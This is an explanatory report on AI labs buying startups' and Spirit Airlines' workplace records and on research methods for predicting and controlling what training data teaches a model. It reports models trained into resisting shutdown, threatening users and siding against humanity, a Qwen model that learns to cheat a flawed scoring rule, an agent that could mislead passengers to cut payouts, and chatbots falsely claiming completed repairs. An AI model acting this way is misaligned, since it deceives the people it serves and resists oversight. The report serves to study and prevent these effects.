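Most sales are far smaller. SimpleClosure, which helps startups shut down, began selling their data in April and had handled more than 150 deals by October, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), a summary of the magazine's article. One founder received about $25,000 for the code of his crypto startup and expected about $15,000 more for its workspace data, including Slack messages.

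Buyers also approach companies that haven't failed. 财联社's *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Mercor contacted Warmly eight days after the startup announced its sale to HubSpot. Mercor offered up to $300,000 for records including Slack chats, code history, files and transcripts of staff meetings, but Warmly's chief executive declined. Protege, a company that helps businesses judge whether they can sell their data, had handled at least $100 million in deals by August, up from about $30 million a year earlier.

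Failed companies still supply many of the workplace records, and this could affect what a model learns. In a company's last months, people leave and money runs out, so its messages may contain unusually many broken promises. A developer who wants examples of reliable work could leave those months out.

New laws could reduce the supply of workplace records. *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a bill in Washington state would prohibit employers from selling these records, even after removing workers' identities.

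### Imitating the employees

The article from 财联社 uses an ordinary IT fault to show why these archives are appealing. A support ticket records that an employee can't log in to a website. Engineers discuss the cause on Slack, the solution is in an email, and the code change is on GitHub.

If a developer trains a model to reproduce every Slack message an engineer wrote, the model learns to write opening messages like "looking into it, will update you tmrw". It also learns how long engineers' replies are and whether they ask questions before agreeing to help.

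With the full archive, the developer could instead join the records into one long example that runs from the ticket to the code change and the final email. The model would then learn to follow a promised repair with the repair itself. This works only if the deployed model has the tools to make the repair. In an ordinary chatbot, which lacks those tools, the same training could produce a confident report of a repair that never happened.

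The joined example would also have gaps, because emails and chats rarely record which logs the engineer opened or which commands failed. A developer would have to reconstruct those steps, perhaps with another model, whose habits could then carry over to the fine-tuned model. Recent archives may also include messages that employees wrote with AI assistants. A model trained to imitate these would pick up some of the assistant's style along with the employees'.

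### Practising the employees' tasks

The same fault could become a practice task for reinforcement learning:

1. The developer sets up a copy of the software with the fault still in it.
2. The model receives the ticket, any earlier messages and the tools it needs to inspect and change the code.
3. When the model finishes, a program checks whether the employee can log in.
4. Training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely.

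The model now reads the engineer's messages instead of learning to write them. If it replies "will update you tmrw" and stops, it gets no reward, because the employee still can't log in. But some other ways of grading the task would bring back the habit of promising an update and stopping.

| How the developer uses the record | Effect on an empty promise |
|---|---|
| Trains the model to imitate every message | More likely |
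| Rewards a working login | Less likely |
| Rewards replies that resemble the engineer's | More likely |
| Has an LLM judge score helpfulness | Depends on whether the judge notices that no work followed |

Office work often has no equivalent of the login check for grading results. SmarterArticles cites a report in *TIME* that reinforcement learning has brought the largest gains in coding, where results are easy to verify. For a task such as calming an angry colleague, a developer may have to use an LLM judge or compare the model's actions with the employee's. If the grader treats the employee's actions as the correct answer, it rewards the model for matching the office's norms as well as its skills.

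Training an agent on an easily measured result can still reward bad conduct. Spirit's records include refunds and vouchers, so a developer could score a customer-service agent by how little it pays out. The agent could then raise its score by misleading passengers about what the airline owes them. This risk should be taken seriously because Anthropic's business-skills training contributed to dishonesty in Opus 4.7.

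A practice environment could also make some promises sensible. If the simulation lasts several days and lets the model set reminders, the model can promise an update tomorrow and then send it. Grading the final result would reward the promises it keeps. But a company might later use the model in software without reminders, where it couldn't keep the same promise.

Developers can combine the two uses. They might first train a model on the employees' messages and then let it practise in the simulation, where any habit of making promises would carry over. They could also train a separate model on the messages to play the colleagues in the simulation. Its vague requests and missed deadlines would be useful because the practising model needs to learn to deal with them.

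### What the buyers have disclosed

Google plans to use Spirit's data for product development and AI training, according to Airways Magazine's *Judge Approves Google's US$10 Million Purchase of Spirit Airlines Data*. The magazine notes that Reuters' account of these plans named no product or model. The magazine's own interpretation is that the linked records could help Google train or test tools that reconstruct how a team handled a task.

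Surge AI buys workplace data to build practice environments, which it calls "reinforcement-learning gyms". Nick Heiner, who leads this work, wants archives with varied situations, disagreements and judgement calls. According to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs*, he may value one company's wide-ranging, detailed Slack conversations above all of another company's chats, email and calendars. Disagreements would also be useful for training a model to imitate employees, because they show people objecting to a request instead of agreeing at once.

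Other companies' descriptions fit either use. Turing, an AI training company, buys code, design documents and internal wikis from closed startups, and says that existing datasets "fail to capture the texture of real work". Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* that SpaceX has discussed buying defunct startups' customer records to train its Grok models. Mercor supplies AI developers, so its customers may decide how to use what it buys.

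As of 13 October 2026, no company had released tests comparing training on real workplace data with the alternatives, according to the summary of *MIT Technology Review*'s article. Google couldn't have tested Spirit's full archive by then, because the court hadn't yet approved the sale. Google's bid shows that it expects the data to be valuable, but not that the data improves a model.

A useful test would compare practice tasks built from a real archive with the same number of invented ones, using the same starting model and grader. It should also measure how honest the trained models are and how often they make empty promises, since a model could get better at office tasks while picking up bad habits.

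### What de-identification leaves in

De-identification removes or replaces details that could show who a record is about. Spirit's sale agreement requires this before Google receives the data. The Next Web's *Google picked and paid for the firm anonymising the Spirit Airlines data* reports that in August the agreement let Google choose and pay the firm that does the work. According to Shepardson's (2026) *Google agrees to additional privacy protections in Spirit Airlines data sale*, after the flight attendants' union objected, Google accepted a check by an independent reviewer chosen in consultation with the unions. Google must also keep the data confidential and may not try to identify anyone in it.

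These terms protect privacy and weren't meant to control what a model learns. Google has published no tests of how they affect a model's behaviour, so any effects are inferred.

Removing names should leave most norms and commitments in place. Tom's reply to Ines, which ended "will send tmrw morning", contains no names, so a program that deletes names would not change it. A model trained on thousands of such replies would be just as likely to agree first and promise the work for later, whether or not the program had been run.

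The agreement also requires the cleaning to preserve "referential integrity across the data set", according to CWA (2026), the flight attendants' parent union. This means that a person or document keeps the same replacement label wherever it appears. If Tom becomes Employee 4127 in a chat, he is also Employee 4127 in the email that delivers the numbers. Consistent labels would make it much easier for a developer to check whether Tom kept his promise, and to train only on promises that people kept.

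The same links make it easier to work out who Tom is. *Lawmakers warn Google could expose Spirit Airlines data* (Smalley, 2026) reports on a letter about the sale in which 121 members of Congress warned that removing names doesn't necessarily make data anonymous. A person's phrasing, job and sequence of actions can identify them, and a model would learn from these same details. Cleaning the data thoroughly enough to hide someone's identity would probably also change the behaviour it records.

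The choice of replacement labels could matter too. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, random codes caused far less forgetting than realistic names, so codes might preserve more of a model's existing knowledge than invented names would. But a model that learns to reproduce the codes might address a customer as "Employee 4127".

The judge's ruling refers to the "transformation" of the data as well as its de-identification. If transformation includes having a language model rewrite messages, it could replace the employees' style with the model's but keep the promises they made.

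Google also agreed to exclude whole categories of records, including medical data, drug and alcohol test results, identification documents, and safety and disciplinary records. Any misconduct in the remaining emails and chats stays in the data, but without the disciplinary records there is less evidence of which messages were part of it.

Suppose 1,000 messages report that an employee completed a check, and 50 of them are false. Managers discovered 40 of the false reports and disciplined the writers. With the disciplinary records, a developer could delete those 40 messages, leaving 10 false reports among 960, or about 1%. Without the records, all 50 false reports would remain, or 5% of the total. A model trained to imitate the messages would learn from the false reports as readily as from the true ones.

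Excluding safety records could have a similar effect. If they include reports in which staff described their own mistakes, the archive would lose some of its best examples of people admitting an error.

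## Can developers predict what a dataset will teach?

Developers can predict some of what a dataset will teach, but no method yet forecasts side effects reliably. Habits that are visible in the data, such as promising to deliver work tomorrow, are easier to predict. Developers can read the data, measure how it would shift the model's internal activity, or compare its training gradients with those of a behaviour they care about. In one broad comparison, the best forecast came from running the same training on a different model and testing the result.

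### Reading the data

Reading a dataset works best for predicting habits that are visible in the text. Suppose a developer reads 200 of Tom's replies, picked at random, and finds that 60% promise later work. The share in the whole log is then probably between 53% and 67%. Training moves a model towards the frequencies in its data, so the 60% figure also roughly predicts how often the model will promise later work when it answers similar requests.

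Side effects are much harder to read off. Ye and colleagues used an automated search to find their 6,575 datasets, each with about 150 prompts and replies that look like ordinary training data. Each dataset makes a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, more likely to show one of eight behaviours:

- recommending self-harm
- encouraging drunk driving
- threatening the user
- resisting shutdown
- writing as a person from the 19th century
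- reacting emotionally to hostile users
- recommending academic careers
- siding with a superior civilisation against humanity

One dataset contains everyday questions that have nothing to do with distress, yet the model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

The team measured three properties of each dataset. To measure elicitation, they fine-tuned the model and gave it 75 to 96 test prompts, most of which don't mention the behaviour. An LLM judge scored each reply from 0 to 1. A dataset qualified if the average score was clearly above the starting model's and at least three replies showed the behaviour. This threshold is low, and many of the effects are modest.

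An LLM judge assessed naturalness by comparing datasets in pairs and choosing the one that looked more like real training data. The test of surprise was whether three LLMs, each reading the dataset, could pick its behaviour from the list of eight. All three picked the wrong behaviour for 20% of the datasets.

Most of the effects also appeared in other models. When the team trained five more models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, 72% of the datasets raised the behaviour in all five. The figure was 84% for datasets whose effects the LLMs had predicted and 53% for datasets whose effects none of them had predicted. So the effects that are hardest to predict from the text also depend more on which model the developer trains.

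In the prediction test, 21 machine-learning researchers judged 64 of the datasets. They saw ten examples from each and could open the rest. Many datasets cause more than one of the eight behaviours, so the team scored the answers in two ways.

| Who predicted | Named any behaviour the dataset causes | Named the behaviour the search was aiming for |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
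| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The second column better tests how well a predictor reads the datasets. About 67% of the datasets made the model resist shutdown, so someone who always predicted resistance, without opening a dataset, would score about 67% in the first column and beat the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol usually gave the same answer when it missed the intended behaviour. A constant answer earns only 12.5% in the second column, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 57% there reflects skill.

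A developer faces a harder problem than everyone in the study, who had a list of eight behaviours and knew that each dataset caused at least one of them. Without such a list, a developer must also decide whether a dataset has any side effect at all, and the study doesn't show how often readers would raise false alarms. But the search favoured datasets whose effects LLMs predicted poorly, so ordinary data may be easier to judge.

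Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts over a wider range of traits in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. For each of 24 traits, such as cooperation or narcissism, they fine-tuned three models on 50 replies showing that trait and measured how the 23 other traits changed. Claude Opus 5.5 then forecast the changes from the trait definitions and test questions. Its best forecasts had a rank correlation of about 0.35 with the real changes, where 1 means the two rankings match and 0 means they are unrelated. When the three models predicted their own changes, the correlation was 0.24.

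An LLM's reading of a dataset may be more useful when combined with other information. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) have an LLM rate how strongly and broadly a dataset pushes a model towards misbehaviour. A simple statistical model then combines the rating with how common that kind of failure is and how prone the target model already is to it. Knowing how common a failure is helps because some side effects follow from many different datasets, as the shutdown result shows. But the researchers conclude that their forecasts can't yet reliably guide the choice of training data.

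### Measuring a direction inside the model

Some datasets show a reader no sign of what they will teach, as in subliminal learning. A second approach therefore measures how the model's internal activity responds to the data, using persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as sycophancy.

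*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes how to find such a direction before any fine-tuning. Researchers record the model's activity on text that shows the trait and on contrasting text that doesn't. They average each group, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1:

$$v = \frac{\bar a_{+} - \bar a_{-}}{\lVert \bar a_{+} - \bar a_{-}\rVert}$$

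They do this at several layers. They then add each layer's direction to the model's activity while it writes, and keep the direction that changes the text most without making it incoherent.

The projection difference then compares the dataset's replies with the ones the model would have written itself. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula for one example. Averaged over a dataset of $n$ examples, it is

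$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v\cdot\left[a(x_i,y_i)-a(x_i,y_i')\right]$$

where $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i$ is the reply in the dataset, $y_i'$ is the starting model's own reply to the same prompt, and $a$ is the model's internal activity at the chosen layer.

Suppose a developer has found a direction for promising to do work later. Tom's replies average 3.0 along it and the model's own replies average 0.5, so the projection difference is 2.5, and training on Tom's log should increase promises. If the model's own replies already averaged 2.9, the difference would be only 0.1, and training on the log would have little effect on promises.

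The result depends on which texts the developer contrasts. If all the promises used to find the direction are casual and all the other replies are formal, the direction will partly measure casualness. Tom's log would then score highly even if he never promised anything. The developer should therefore write both sets in the same tone.

Kowal and colleagues tested several ways of scoring examples on datasets that were half harmless and half bad, such as mathematics with mistakes or wrong medical advice. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and measured how "evil" its answers were. Projection difference, one of these methods, worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with medical advice. It was less reliable for the mathematics data, which has little in common with questions about morals. This is a serious weakness, because developers most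 need help predicting effects on subjects unlike the training data.

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict both the direction and size of a side effect without fine-tuning the model. They averaged the model's internal activity over the training examples, then added that average to its activity while it answered test questions. Their datasets were meant to create a preference without mentioning it, and neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o detected it in the text. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target as its favourite.

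| Target | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are close. The third has the right direction, but a developer relying on it would expect a mild preference and get a model that almost always names Reagan. The last has the wrong direction. Ordinary data also cut the New York rate, to 0.8%, so the fall seems to come from fine-tuning in general, an effect this method doesn't capture.

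The method did no better at comparing safety risks. It predicted that two sets of ordinary instructions would reduce the model's safety more than two sets of code would, but the code reduced it more. The researchers also tried several strengths for the added activity and reported the best result. This may make the method look more accurate than it would be in practice, since a developer who doesn't know the outcome can't tell which strength is best.

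Both techniques require the developer to choose a behaviour to test for. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, avoid this by having software list the concepts a dataset might teach. They use sparse autoencoder features to find how preferred replies differ from rejected ones in preference data, which includes both for each prompt. With this method, they found that training on Dolci, a widely used public dataset, made a model easier to trick into harmful answers. A Slack log has only one reply to each message, so a developer would have to supply a second for comparison, perhaps by having the starting model answer the same message.

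### Comparing gradients

A third approach estimates what training on each example would do to a particular reply. The gradient of the loss shows how the loss changes as each weight changes. A training step on an example $z$ moves the weights against that example's gradient, by an amount set by the learning rate $\eta$. To first order, the loss on a target reply $z'$ then changes by

$$\ell(z';\theta_{t+1})-\ell(z';\theta_t)\approx-\eta\,\nabla\ell(z';\theta_t)\cdot\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)$$

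where $\theta_t$ stands for the weights before the step. If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on $z$ makes the target reply more likely. If they point in opposing directions, it makes the reply less likely.

A hypothetical model has two weights and a learning rate of 0.1. When a user asks about a missing file, the target is the honest reply "I can't see it, could you attach it?", and its gradient is (2, 1).

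- In one training example, a colleague asks for a missing spreadsheet, and the gradient is (1, 1). The dot product is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, so the target's loss falls by about 0.3. If the loss covers the whole reply, its probability rises by about 35%.
- In the other, Tom writes "will send tmrw morning", and the gradient is (−1, 0.5). The dot product is 2 × (−1) + 1 × 0.5 = −1.5, so the loss rises by about 0.15 and the probability of the honest reply falls by about 14%.

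The first example helps and the second harms, though neither contains the target reply. A developer could score a whole log this way and add up the results, but the estimate becomes less accurate as training moves the weights away from where the gradients were measured.

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, used this idea to choose training data for a particular skill. They briefly trained a model on a random 5% of about 270,000 examples, then computed a gradient for each example in the full set. They compared these with the gradients of a few examples of the skill and kept the best-matching 5%. Training on that selection often worked better than training on everything. Gradients from a small model were also useful for choosing a larger model's training data.

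Xia and colleagues corrected the simple formula in two ways. Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each gradient using earlier ones, so the researchers used Adam's actual update for the training example. They also found that the method favoured short replies, because these have larger gradients when the loss is averaged over tokens. A Slack message such as "np!" could look far more influential than it is, so they compared only the directions of the gradients, not their sizes.

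*LESS* is used to find data that teaches something useful, but gradients can also help find data that causes harm. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment mainly with influence functions, an older statistical method that also compares gradients but adds a term for the curvature of the loss. They trained OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and scored how much each example contributed to misaligned answers on other subjects. They then removed a fifth of the data and retrained the model twelve times for each choice of which fifth to remove.

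| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None, or chosen at random | About 45% |
| Highest gradient scores | About 40% |
| Lowest gradient scores | Almost 55% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard, a safety classifier | About 47% |

The repeated training makes the five-point fall fairly credible. The team found larger differences when it trained on only a tenth of the data. The highest-scoring tenth produced about 20 points more misalignment than a random tenth, and the lowest-scoring tenth about 20 points less. Every example was bad advice, so a reader would probably have rejected them all. Gradients therefore carry information that a reader judging harm would miss. But removing the worst fifth left most of the misalignment in place, so a developer can't fix such a dataset by deleting a few of the worst examples.

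These scores are more useful for explaining a side effect afterwards than for predicting it, because Paulo and colleagues computed them from the answers of a model they had already fine-tuned on the data. The scores also worked best for the model that produced them. This is less encouraging than the transfer between models that Xia and colleagues found, perhaps because the examples that teach a skill vary less from model to model than the examples that cause a side effect.

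Gradient scores can also favour superficial matches. In one test by Kowal and colleagues, a model's violent advice about revenge mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Standard influence functions traced it to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. When the researchers used a direction for "evil" as the target instead of the reply, the top examples were about oppression, crime and conspiracy theories. This method also did better than standard influence functions in their retraining tests. *LESS* and these results show that gradient scores can be useful, but *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of changing the data.

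### What the three approaches require

| Approach | What the developer must know beforehand | Cost | Main failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Nothing, but a list of possible behaviours helps | Minutes of a person's or an LLM's time per dataset | Misses effects that have no visible sign in the text |
| Projection difference | The trait, with contrasting examples of it | 142 seconds per 1,000 examples | Less reliable when the side effect is far from the data's subject |
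| Gradients | A target reply or trait, and sometimes an already fine-tuned model | About 1,160 seconds per 1,000 examples, plus preparation | Can favour superficial matches, and scores suit other models less well |

The timings come from Kowal and colleagues' tests and would differ for other models. Most of the running time for projection difference goes to generating the model's own replies. Leaving them out cuts the time to 57 seconds, but the score no longer shows whether the model already behaves that way.

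The last two approaches are limited less by the resources they need than by requiring a developer to name the trait to measure. A developer who suspects that a log will teach a model to make empty promises can measure that directly. But nobody would think to check whether a list of bird names will teach a model a preference for the 19th century.

### Training a trial copy

Developers can instead test the effect directly by fine-tuning a copy of the model, or a smaller model, on the dataset or a sample of it, and giving the result a broad set of tests. This requires no theory of how the data will affect the model, only tests that would reveal the effect. The best evidence for this approach comes from Hunter and colleagues, who compared several ways of forecasting how supervised fine-tuning on one trait would change a model's other traits.

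| Basis for the forecast | Rank correlation with the real changes |
|---|---|
| The same training on the other two models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt that asks for the trait | 0.58 |
| The average effect of training on other traits | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's forecast | About 0.35 |
| Training on neutral replies | 0.34 |
| The model's own forecast | 0.24 |

A correlation of 0.71 accounts for about half of the variation in rank, so a trial on another model is informative but leaves a lot unexplained. A developer who knows which trait the data shows can use a system prompt instead, without training anything. They could tell the starting model to agree to every request and promise the work for tomorrow, then run the same broad tests.

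The third row matters because much of what changed didn't depend on the trait in the data. Whatever Hunter and colleagues taught Qwen3.5-9B, the model tended to move back towards its pretrained version, with replies that showed less concern for the user and fewer refusals of harmful requests. If a trial copy trained on Tom's messages refuses less often, the content of his messages may not be the cause. To check, the developer should train a second copy on the same number of neutral replies and compare the two.

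Trials can reveal effects that few readers would expect. Training on cooperative replies made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests, by an average of 0.84 standard deviations. Office messages contain a lot of cooperation, so a developer who trains on them should test for this effect. Hunter and colleagues ran each kind of training only once per model, but chance is a less likely explanation because all three models changed in the same direction.

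A trial can still miss an effect if the trial model is too small. The 19th-century persona, for example, was much weaker in small open models than in GPT-4.1. Ye and colleagues' high rate of transfer doesn't rule this out, because their search kept only datasets that affected a model with 1.7 billion parameters and would have missed any that affect only large models.

The trial may also be too short, because new facts cause most of their harm late in training. It should also use the same training method as the real run, because in Hunter and colleagues' experiments the side effects of reinforcement learning correlated at only 0.42 with those of supervised fine-tuning on the same traits. So a trial that trains a model to imitate an office archive would be a poor guide to the effects of reinforcement learning on tasks built from that archive.

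Some tools predict the result of a full run from a short one, but they usually predict performance. *TuneAhead* (2026) uses dataset statistics and signals from a brief probe run, and warns that its method isn't a safety filter. Good performance can even hide side effects. When a model quickly learns to reproduce Tom's messages, its loss falls, but it is also learning to make his promises. To watch for side effects during the trial, a developer could measure the model's position along several trait directions at each saved checkpoint, as *Trait-space Monitoring* proposes.

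The tests need enough prompts to detect a rare behaviour. Suppose the starting model invents a file's contents in 1% of replies and the fine-tuned model does so in 3%. With 100 prompts, the developer would expect one case before training and three after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 prompts, they would expect 10 and 30, which is strong evidence of a change. Testing for 20 behaviours at that scale would take 20,000 replies from each model, so for a small trial the tests may cost more than the training.

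## Which ways of selecting, rewriting and labelling data control the transfer?

Developers can control what a model picks up from a dataset in five main ways: deleting examples, selecting ones with a consistent style, rewriting replies, labelling where the text came from, or adding training instructions that ask for an unwanted habit so that the model doesn't adopt it as a default. Rewriting worked best in a direct comparison, where it reduced the side effects of training on bad medical advice far more than deleting the same examples did. Labels and training instructions tie a habit to a cue, so the habit can return when a user's message resembles that cue. None of the main experiments used office messages, so applying their results to promises is an inference.

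### Deleting examples

To filter a dataset, a developer decides what counts as a bad example, scores every example, drops those that score above a threshold and trains on the rest. The score can come from a keyword search, an LLM judge, or a measure based on, for example, persona vectors or the gradients used in *LESS*.

Suppose an office archive contains 10,000 replies in the same proportions as the invented log of 100. A filter removes 90% of the deferrals and wrongly removes 5% of the other replies.

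| Kind of reply | Before | After | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defers | 6,000 | 600 | 13.6% |
| Asks a question | 2,500 | 2,375 | 54.0% |
| Sends the person elsewhere | 1,000 | 950 | 21.6% |
| Delivers | 500 | 475 | 10.8% |
| Total | 10,000 | 4,400 | 100% |

The filter cuts deferrals from 60% of the data to under 14%. But it adds no delivered answers and removes some, so their share rises only because the total shrank. A model that matched the filtered data would mostly ask questions. At a temperature of 0.5, with each kind of reply treated as a single choice, it would ask a question 79% of the time and deliver an answer 3% of the time.

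*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) compared deleting bad training data with correcting it, using emergent misalignment as the test case. The training set combined 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice with the same number of ordinary chat replies. After training on all of it, Qwen2.5-14B gave misaligned answers to general questions 28.5% of the time. Epifano then chose some of the bad advice at random and either deleted it or had another model correct it.

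| Share of bad advice changed | Misaligned after deletion | Misaligned after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Deleting half the bad advice lowered the rate by only 2.2 percentage points. A third of the remaining data was still bad advice, which may be enough to cause misalignment, since Wang and colleagues saw it when 25% of their health answers were wrong. Deletion was also at a slight disadvantage because every model trained for the same number of steps, so examples in a smaller dataset were repeated more often. After half the bad advice was deleted, the model trained on bad examples about 4,570 times in total, compared with 3,424 times after half was rewritten. This could explain part of the gap between the columns, but probably not most of it.

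Choosing the examples more carefully may not help much. Epifano reports that Dohun Lee and colleagues (2026) removed the 10% or 25% of fine-tuning documents that several methods ranked as most responsible for seven behaviours of OLMo 3. For six of the seven, this did no better than removing documents at random. Lee's group suspects that the data brought out behaviours the model already had, and that many other documents could therefore do the same.

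Chen, Lee and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they gave their forecasts to an LLM, which used them to filter 1,000 examples from UltraChat, a public chat dataset. On multiple-choice tests, the filtered data added the least misalignment of the four options they tried, or tied for the least, in all four models. But the results were mixed when they compared this filtering with deleting the same number of examples at random. In simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the benefit was within the margin of error.

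Deletion is most promising when a developer can remove the whole source of a habit. Anthropic did this by removing its business-skills training, though the next model was also worse at business. Deletion is harder in an office archive, where the deferrals are spread through the same threads as everything the developer wants to keep.

### Selecting for a consistent style

*LIMA* had shown that 1,000 carefully chosen examples could set a model's style, but people had to choose them. *SCAR* automated the choice in 2024:

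1. Collect questions that people have answered.
2. Have GPT-3.5 Turbo reword each human answer, and also answer each question from scratch.
3. Train a small model to score the from-scratch answers highest, the reworded ones next and the human ones lowest, using only pairs in which both answers pass a quality check.
4. Score a new dataset with that model and keep the top examples.

The order reflects how much the answers vary, since the reworded ones have GPT-3.5's consistent wording but keep the varied human ideas. When answers were of similar quality, models generally learned more from the more consistent ones.

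The researchers used the method to choose training examples for OLMo 7B from a set of 320,000. The model's answers beat GPT-4's 3.9% of the time when it was trained on the full set, 5.6% with 5,000 selected examples, and 4.1% with 2,500. A coding model also did slightly better with 2,500 of its 13,000 examples than with all of them. In both cases the model trained on the full set was the official release, so other details of the training may have differed. In another coding test, using fewer examples usually lowered the score.

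Selecting the data takes little compute, because GPT-3.5 answers only 16,000 questions, twice each, and a small model does the scoring. It saves compute later by shortening the training runs.

Rewarding consistency in an office archive is risky. The most uniform replies may be variations on "will do tmrw", so a method that favoured typical replies would keep these deferrals. *SCAR* instead favours text that resembles GPT-3.5's, so it would probably reject most Slack messages, including the useful ones. When trained on a weaker model's answers without the quality check, its scorer tended to choose replies that were consistent but wrong or unhelpful.

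### Rewriting replies and adding better ones

Rewriting keeps the prompt and replaces the reply. Epifano gave a model each question with its bad answer and asked it to write accurate, safe advice in the same format and tone, within 25% of the original length. Epifano also told the model not to simply refer the person to someone else. A judge scored how bad the advice was out of 100, and the score fell from 81.0 to 1.7 after rewriting.

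Correcting a quarter of the bad advice also improved the model's answers to new medical questions, which scored 12.9 points higher than when that advice was deleted. Correction also reduced misalignment more than deletion did in a second model, Gemma 4 12B, and with bad financial advice. In a separate test, Epifano trained Qwen to cheat on tasks with a flawed scoring rule. Deleting a quarter of the cheating examples left its cheating score unchanged at about 63 out of 100, while replacing them with honest attempts lowered it by 21 points.

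Several controls help show why rewriting works. When Epifano had a tenth of the bad advice reworded without changing its content, the misalignment rate was 29.6%, slightly above the original 28.5%, so new wording alone doesn't seem to help. Deleting a quarter of the bad advice and adding correct answers to other medical questions gave 23.1%, between deletion (26.8%) and rewriting (19.5%). Some of the benefit of rewriting therefore comes from having more correct medical answers, whichever questions they answer. How much is uncertain, because most versions of the data had only three training runs.

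Good answers on unrelated subjects also helped, and a model's rewrites of them helped more than the versions written by people. After deleting a quarter of the bad advice, Epifano added answers to questions about home repairs, bicycles, the outdoors and pets. The rate was 26.3% with the human-written answers and 21.8% with the rewrites. The rewrites may have worked better because they were more familiar to the model being trained. Ren and colleagues found that Mistral often learned better from text closer to its own.

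Developers can also add the good answers afterwards. Epifano took the model trained on all the bad advice and trained it for another 107 steps, about an eighth as long as the original run.

| Extra training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5% |
| Ordinary chat replies | 14.9% |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% |
| Corrected versions of the bad advice | 2.4% |

This looks much better than editing half the data beforehand. But Epifano didn't test whether the misalignment would return in conversations that resembled the original training data, and other experiments show that it can.

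Suppose the filter again catches 5,400 deferrals in the invented archive, and that 2,000 of them answered requests a model could meet from the conversation alone, such as the blog post. A writer replaces those with the finished work. The other 3,400 requests needed a file or a login, so the writer replaces each deferral with a request for what is missing. The writer leaves unchanged the 200 replies that the filter caught by mistake. The archive still has 10,000 replies, but now 25% deliver the work, 34% ask for what is missing and only 6% defer.

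The 3,400 need the most care. Made-up contents would teach the model to invent things, and a reply that says something is missing has to be used only when it really is missing.

Rewriting a few thousand replies is cheap. Epifano estimates that using an LLM judge to pick out the worst examples costs a few dollars. A gradient-based ranking took about 12 hours on a high-end graphics processor, plus 20 training runs to check it. The examples it selected were less useful than the judge's.

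Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, estimate that rewriting a large archive takes, in the worst case, about a third of the computing needed to train on the same data. A smaller rewriting model reduces the computing needed, and the developer can reuse the rewritten data for later models.

One test of the method was removing private details, which Google must also do with Spirit's records. On more than 20,000 sentences, Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrote 99% of the private details, while a commercial detection service flagged 53%. Gemini's precision was 0.80, so about one in five of the numbers it changed was harmless, such as a scientific measurement. Smaller models caught a similar share of the private details but altered more harmless numbers. In an airline's archive, such an error could make a correct fuel figure wrong.

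### Labelling the source

A developer who wants to keep office messages and ordinary assistant replies in one dataset can attach a source label to each example, such as "Source: office chat". Without labels, a model that matches its data gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_s p(s\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,s)$$

where $s$ runs over the sources. The first factor is the chance that a prompt like this came from source $s$, and the second is how often that source gives this reply.

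Suppose colleagues in the office chat defer 60% of requests and the assistant replies never defer. If a request is equally likely to have come from either source, the model defers it 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 30% of the time. It defers a casual request that is 90% likely to be from the office chat 54% of the time, and a formal request that is 10% likely to be from there 6% of the time. A tester who writes full sentences can therefore find the model reliable even though it often defers requests from a colleague who types "can u do this".

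If a label in the prompt names the source, the model doesn't have to infer it, and the sum reduces to the single term $p(y\mid x,s)$, which is 60% for office chat and zero for the assistant. The developer then deploys the model with the assistant's label or no label. In a real network, some of the habit may still transfer from office chat to the assistant.

The best-known results on labels come from pretraining. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao and colleagues put each document's web address before its text, then removed the addresses near the end of training so the model could work without them. This made pretraining up to 33% faster and added almost no computation. Adding a suitable address to a prompt also improved some results and reduced harmful output. Gao and colleagues didn't study how the labels interact with later fine-tuning, so the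 result doesn't show that labels would keep an office habit from spreading.

Labels may also affect how much a model relies on a source. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) raises this possibility based on experiments with language models and one with images of handwritten digits. If it applies to office archives, a model might rely more on text labelled as closed support tickets than on text labelled as chat, where many promises were never kept.

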